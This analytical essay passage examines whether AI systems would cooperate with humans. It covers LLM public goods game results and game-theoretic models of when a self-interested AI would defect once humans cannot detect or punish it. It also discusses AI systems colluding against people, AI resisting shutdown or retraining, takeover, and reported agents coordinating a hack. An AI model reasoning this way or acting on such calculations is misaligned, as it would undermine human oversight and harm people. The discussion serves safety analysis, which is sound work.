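Groups of language models have also played public goods games, in which each member decides how much to put into a common fund. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round, agents first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally within each group. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to give another agent one token or to take away three. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. Both totals include an allowance of 20 tokens for sanctions.

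The table gives results for two conventional models and several reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A free rider is an agent that contributes at most a quarter of its tokens.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 | 48.1 |
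| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

People and Llama 3.3 reached similar levels of cooperation but enforced it differently. People who had played a similar game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama, but they used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama used rewards almost exclusively.

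The last row shows that enforcing cooperation does not always produce an efficient outcome. The agents' average contribution of 12.6 would have earned each of them about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. They actually earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed anything, because punishment took away more than contributing had gained.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. Their evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is less certain, because o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer, and the conventional and reasoning models differ in other aspects of their training. Unlike Payne and Alloui-Cros, they also gave the agents no goal, so a model's contribution could reflect how it interpreted the purpose of the game. The percentages in these studies may not apply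 to the far more capable models that companies have since released.

### What the models have in common

Two language models from different companies may both cooperate, but they were probably trained on many of the same stories about greedy neighbours and explanations of tit-for-tat. Their makers also trained them to be helpful to people. The two models are therefore no more independent than two villages with the same founders. Runs of a single model are even less independent, because they differ only by chance.

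A rough calculation shows how much training on human data can weaken the evidence that unrelated minds converge on cooperation. An observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they do. She expects two language models to both cooperate with probability 0.95 if unrelated minds converge and 0.9 if they don't, because the models would copy human cooperation in either case. Seeing both cooperate raises her confidence in convergence only to 51 percent. For two agents trained without human data, the corresponding probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.3, and seeing both cooperate would raise her confidence from 50 to 76 percent.

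Several of the researchers tried to limit the problem. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that matches of uncertain length against unfamiliar opponents leave a model little to recall from its training. The models were therefore probably not reciting moves, but the lesson that a short future favours defection appears in any textbook account of the game. Ashery and colleagues reworded their instructions and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, and collective bias still appeared. It also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 without the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions. These checks show that the bias doesn't depend on familiar letters or that additional training, but not how the agents would have responded to success and failure if they had never learned from human writing.

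Shared training data should make models more alike, so it explains their disagreements less easily than their agreements. Claude and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions in the same game, and two other models cooperated in 2 and 96 percent of moves under the same conditions. Vallinder and Hughes reasonably conclude that language models are not universally capable of evolving cooperation as humans do. But these cases are weaker evidence about minds in general, since a model that keeps cooperating at δ = 0.25 may have misunderstood its situation.

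### An experiment that would separate the levels

A better test would start with reinforcement learners trained without human data, like those in the berry experiment, but would let them develop their own norms. They might fish in a simulated bay where the stock recovers only if most of them limit their catch. An agent could cut another's nets but would lose some reward by doing so. The experimenters would not label any action as cooperation, mark offenders or reward agents for punishing them.

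The environments would need to vary in the conditions that matter according to the theories: how often the same agents meet, how well they can see one another's catches, whether the bay has natural boundaries, and whether the agents can share the gains equally. Half of the populations could fish in a mirror image of the bay, so that researchers would not mistake a left or right bias in the learning method for a feature of the problem. The learners should also vary in their learning methods and in how much they can remember. Otherwise all the populations might share a quirk like Llama 3.1's preference for M.

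Each combination would need many runs from different random starting points, because a few runs can agree by chance. If populations choose at random between two equally good conventions, five runs will all agree about 6 percent of the time, while at least 18 of 20 runs will agree in only about one in 2,500 sets of 20. The experimenters would also have to count every population that collapsed, since leaving those out would recreate the bias towards surviving societies.

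They could then measure the four levels separately, as in the table.

| Level | Measurement | Evidence against convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation itself | How often agents hold back when overfishing would pay more at once | Many populations keep overfishing although they are patient enough to cooperate |
| Enforcement | What a scripted overfisher gains or loses after joining a trained population | Populations protect cooperation in ways that have no common logic, or don't protect it |
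| Efficiency | Whether another sustainable arrangement would give every agent more | Many populations remain in wasteful arrangements |
| Particular norms | Whether rules inferred from half of the runs predict behaviour in the other half | Each population follows its own rules |

The scripted overfisher would show how a population responds to offences even if none of its own members commit any. A second scripted agent could break a harmless local habit, to test whether the population punishes only behaviour that damages the stock. Moving trained agents from one population to another would also test norms, in a similar way to the test Stastny and colleagues used. If the newcomers did as well as the natives, the two populations would share whatever rules the game requires. If both populations had cooperated beforehand and the newcomers did badly, the populations would have converged on cooperation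 but not on how to cooperate.

Language models could play the same game for comparison. If they agreed on norms where the reinforcement learners did not, human text would be a likely source of the agreement, though the two kinds of agent also differ in other ways. A version without selection, like the neutral condition in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, would show how far each population drifts from the agents' habits alone.

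Failure to cooperate would need a separate check, since a learner may overfish only because it is too limited to discover anything better. The experimenters could train some agents alongside scripted partners that reciprocate. If those agents learned to hold back, and agents trained only with one another did not, the learners would be able to follow the cooperative equilibrium but have trouble finding it on their own.

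## Whether convergence would secure cooperation with humans

Even if experiments like this one succeeded, and learners trained without human data repeatedly came to cooperate with each other, that would not show that advanced AI systems will cooperate with people. For that, the systems must have a concept of cooperation, act on it, count humans among their partners, and leave humans a share of the gains that humans could accept.

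The easiest claim to accept is that AI systems will understand cooperation. Even a system that had never read about tit-for-tat could work out from the payoffs why retaliation deters defection. But Critch points out that a civilization can recognize a norm without adhering to it. A successful swindler, for example, has to know what people expect from an honest partner. Whether an AI system cooperates depends on its goals and on what it would lose by defecting.

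### What an AI system would lose by defecting

Put an AI system in Ana's place and humanity in Ben's, with the same payoffs, and assume that the system cares only about its own. If both hold back, it earns 3 a round. If it defects, it earns 5 in that round and some amount w in every later round. Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δw/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/(5 − w). The last column of the table treats δ as the probability of another round and gives the number of rounds the system must expect, including the present one.

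| Earnings per round after defecting (w) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | None below 1 | None is enough |

The value of w depends on how humans can respond to a defection. If they can shut the system down for good, w might be 0. If they can only stop trading with it, and it can replace most of what they supplied, w might be 2.5. If w is 3, the system does as well without human cooperation as with it, so even a perfectly patient system has no reason to refrain from defecting. Humans who lose the power to retaliate therefore lose this protection, however well the system understands the theory.

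Humans also have to notice the defection. Suppose they catch a defecting system with probability q in each round, and it keeps earning 5 until they do. The threshold for δ then becomes 2/(2 + q(3 − w)). If w is 1, the threshold is 0.5 when humans always catch the defection and 0.91 when q is 0.1.

Cooperation also depends on how long the system expects to remain vulnerable to human retaliation. Suppose its δ is 0.95, but in each round it has a 20 percent chance of becoming immune to retaliation. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which meets the threshold when w is 1 but not when w is 2.5. If everyone knew when retaliation would stop working, cooperation could break down well before then by backward induction, as in a game with a known last season.

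### AI systems that cooperate with one another

A system that has cheated humans can still deal with other AI systems. If they offer it terms as good as humans did, w is 3 and humans have no leverage over it. Convergence on cooperation among AI systems could therefore make humans less safe, because systems that cooperate better with one another need people less.

Other AI systems could also protect humans. Suppose one system earns 3 a round from humans, who can't retaliate, and 3 from a second system, which defects permanently against anyone that cheats humans. If the first system cheats both partners at once, it earns 10 in that round and 4 a round afterwards (3 from whatever replaces its dealings with humans and 1 from mutual defection with the second system). If it cheats neither, it earns 6 a round. Cheating neither earns it at least as much overall when δ is 2/3 or more, so humans can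 be safe without any power of their own.

However, these payoffs give the other AI system no reason to adopt that policy. It could ignore how humans fare and punish only those that cheat it, which would be equally stable. As in the net-burning village, enforcement doesn't determine which rule gets enforced.

AI agents have already coordinated in ways that harmed outsiders. OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to organize a hack of another company, an incident covered in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. If such agents are copies of one model, their coordination is weak evidence about reciprocity. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. Such copies have no conflict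 of interest for reciprocity to overcome.

Two copies of a system might cooperate without reciprocity even if they want different things. If they always make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, they can only both cooperate and earn 3 each, or both defect and earn 1 each. They could then cooperate even in a game they play only once, with no prospect of retaliation. This would not show how either copy would treat a human, whose choices do not mirror its own. Pairing systems that differ in both training and goals would be a better test.

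### Legal rights as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems a relationship with humans that is worth keeping. Under current law, an AI system is property that its owner may retrain or delete. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has reason to replace it and it has reason to resist. In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it, and the payoffs are Ana and Ben's multiplied by 1,000. An attack is meant to disempower the other side permanently, so there is no later round in which to retaliate. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if they had ignored each other.

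Salib and Goldstein argue that several obvious remedies would fail. Threatening AI systems with legal penalties would do little to deter them, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be shut down would harm humans about as much as it helped the systems, so the systems would doubt that humans would honour it for long. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

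They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. A system could then trade a vaccine design for computing time. Without contracts, their example of a small trade is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ana and Ben's. A court that awards damages reduces the payoff for cheating from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 from honest trade. The two sides can repeat honest trade for as long as neither attacks, while a successful attack yields 5,000 once. After 1,667 trades, the total from trading is greater.

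This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only require more trades, but this is true only for very patient agents. The discounted value of endless trade is 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994 from one trade to the next. For a less patient system, no number of trades is enough. How demanding this threshold is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, it means valuing next year's payoffs at about 80 percent of this year's, and with thousands of trades a day, almost any long-term planner would meet it. The proposal therefore depends mainly on how much trade with humans is worth each year compared with everything an attacker could seize.

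Peace would still be only one of two equilibria. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the resulting game is a stag hunt, in which each side should attack if it expects the other to. Let C be the value of lasting trade to an AI system, and p the probability it gives to humans keeping the peace. Keeping the peace itself is worth pC, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so peace is the better choice when

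p > 1,000/(C − 4,000).

The system has to be more than 91 percent confident in humans if C is 5,100, but only 17 percent if C is 10,000. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack, and Salib and Goldstein expect that it would be. They also recommend granting the rights while AI systems are still weak, because humans would then be giving up the chance to exploit them, which makes the gesture harder to dismiss as empty talk.

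The rights would also make punishment possible. Courts could fine a system that owned property or bar it from a market, in proportion to what it had done. This is the most convincing part of the proposal, because it gives humans milder responses than an all-out attack and widens the gap between what a system earns by cooperating and what it keeps after defecting.

Rights would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity with trivial losses, or one that had nothing to gain from trading with people. They could also help a system reach that position, since it could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and would not give them rights to privacy or reproduction. They argue that rights would reduce the danger on balance. In their model, conflict is practically certain without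 rights, and at worst rights delay it until humans are less able to win. One critic expected this worst case to occur. The argument is weaker if conflict without rights is merely possible, because rights could then cause a conflict that might otherwise never have happened.

### How little humans might accept

Both sides can prefer peace to war even if peace leaves one of them with almost nothing. To show that there is room for a bargain, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. But if the AI systems had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could expect 76 percent from fighting and humans could expect 4 percent. Both sides would then prefer a peace that left humans with 5 percent.

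The same is true of cooperation in the repeated game, as in Ana and Ben's lopsided bargain of (4.2, 1.2). The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other side can hold a player to, and it can be less than the player needs. If humans were the side getting 1.2 and needed 2 a round to live decently, this bargain would be stable but too small for them. If AI systems came to control the supply of food and energy, they could push the human minmax payoff below 1, and bargains even worse for humans would become sustainable.

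Salib and Goldstein expect humans to do better mainly because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return even if she could do it herself in half an hour, because she can bill $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system with the goal of finding prime numbers and a shortage of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because using its chips to control robots would leave fewer for finding primes. It might do this even if it were better than people at every task. They concede that the argument would not hold if the system were short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy.

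In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the argument from comparative advantage. Comparative advantage assumes that all the workers stay alive, and does not show that their work is worth the resources needed to sustain them. Owners sent horses to glue factories when it was no longer profitable to feed them. Suppose a person needs 8 units of energy a day and does work that saves an AI system 5. The system gains at most 5 by trading with her but 8 by taking her energy, so trade alone gives it no reason to leave her alive.

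In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein answered that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. Such an advantage could help people find work, but it wouldn't ensure that they could live on the wages. People might also live on what they already own, if AI systems still respected their ownership after the systems no longer needed human labour.

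### Those too weak to bargain

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing without our permission. For Hume, rules of justice and property exist because they are useful to people who need one another's restraint. He thought our relationship to animals was plainly like the one he imagined. AI systems would have the same relationship to us if they became strong enough.

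David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) builds a moral theory on mutual advantage. It holds that self-interested people do best if they are disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, provided they can usually recognize one another. They also need a starting point for dividing the gains, and Gauthier excludes from it any advantage that one side obtained by making the other worse off.

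That restriction can make a large difference to the weaker side. Suppose an AI system and humans can produce 6 together and divide it as they like. If each would get 1 without an agreement, they gain 4 by cooperating, which Gauthier's rule would in this simple case divide equally, giving each side 3 in total. Now suppose the system can threaten to take nearly everything, leaving itself with 4.9 and humans with 0.1. If the bargain started from there, which Gauthier would not allow, an equal division of the remaining gain of 1 would give the system 5.4 and humans 0.6.

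But a self-interested system may not accept the restriction. Gauthier argues that people have little reason to keep a coerced bargain once the coercion ends. This gives the stronger party a reason to bargain fairly only if it might lose its power to coerce. He also accepts that this kind of morality excludes beings who can't contribute to mutual benefit, including animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Many philosophers see this as a good reason to reject the theory as an account of what we owe one another, but it could still be right about how purely self-interested agents would treat the weak.

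### Whether AI systems would be kind

Hume's weaker creatures have to rely on kindness. One reason to hope that AI systems would be kind is that people who really care about others, and can show it, tend to do well. Sociopaths haven't taken over the population, partly because people are good at noticing partners who only pretend to care. Perhaps AI systems that learned among other agents and were rewarded for treating them well would also come to care about others.

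Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* argues against this hope. He assumes that kindness helped our ancestors mainly by making it easier to form alliances, and says that taking on some of an ally's goals is only one way to win trust. An agent could also win trust by having a long record of honesty, being easy for others to read, or merging completely with its allies. The programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, for example, don't need to care about each other.

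Minds that take on some of their partners' goals might still differ in how many they adopt, how soon they lose patience and which kinds of cheating they respond to. Soares thinks humans may feel empathy because they model other people with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. An AI system might model humans completely differently from how it models itself, so that representing someone's pain would not cause it anything like pain.

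He also expects that a system's kindness might not survive reflection. A system might notice that it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. It could remove the inconsistency by being kind to everyone or to no one. Small differences in how systems resolve such conflicts could therefore lead to very different behaviour.

In the discussion of Soares's post, several researchers agreed that evolution-like competition among AI systems would be a bad way to produce kindness. But they pointed out that developers don't have to repeat human evolution and can instead study the social instincts of living people, as the Wright brothers studied birds. One argued that the history of these instincts matters only through the design it produced, which developers could imitate with ordinary neural networks. The same researcher suggested that an agent that already valued altruism,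 and endorsed valuing it, would try to avoid any change to itself that it foresaw would remove that value. This is a reasonable answer to Soares's worry about reflection, although the researcher conceded that it may be hard to get a system to endorse the value in the first place.

These replies give some reason to hope that developers could build kind systems on purpose, but no reason to think that unrelated minds become kind by themselves. Soares could therefore be right about what happens by default but too pessimistic about what careful design can do.

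In the discussion of his essay on Schelling goodness, Critch said he suspected it would probably be easier to align AI systems with norms that any civilization could derive than with arbitrary ones, "for better or for worse". He had not yet argued for this in detail. One reason to take it seriously is that a system that reflected on a derivable norm could find an argument for keeping it, but would find none for an arbitrary rule its developers had taught it, such as keeping off beaches on Thursdays.

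Critch's argument might not extend to humans, however. An AI system could understand perfectly that stealing harms a larger system, but think that humans contribute nothing to that system and make an exception for us. Even if it made no exception, the expectations that the norm against stealing protects could come to include very little human property.

Critch also claims, more modestly, that humans and AI systems are less likely to end up in a mutually destructive conflict if both give some weight to norms of this kind. The stag hunt gives this some support, because when lasting trade is worth 10,000, each side needs only 17 percent confidence that the other will keep the peace. A norm that both sides recognize, and that each knows the other recognizes, could provide that much confidence even if neither fully trusts the other to follow it.

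### What each level would assure

If AI systems converged at one of the four levels, or only on the concept of cooperation, humans could rely on some things and not others.

| What AI systems converge on | What humans could expect | What humans could not count on |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of cooperation | Systems that understand promises, offers and threats | Systems that keep their promises |
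| Cooperation itself | Systems that keep cooperating with some partners | Being among those partners |
| Enforcement logic | Good treatment while humans can detect defection and respond to it | Any protection after that |
| Efficient outcomes | No arrangements that leave both sides worse off than necessary | A tolerable share |
| Particular norms | Whatever the norms protect, if the systems follow them and apply them to humans | Norms that suit humans |

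Efficiency would give humans the least protection, because an efficient world might have no wars and also no people. If the AI system always defects and humans always cooperate, the system gets 5 and humans get 0. This outcome is efficient because no other outcome is better for humans without being worse for the system.

Of these, a particular norm could help humans the most, because only a norm could refer to them directly. The most useful norm would have AI systems punish one another for mistreating humans, which could protect people who had no means of retaliating. In the earlier example, this norm was stable for systems with a δ of at least 2/3, but so was ignoring what happened to humans. People would therefore have to establish the norm deliberately, preferably while they could still do some of the punishing themselves.
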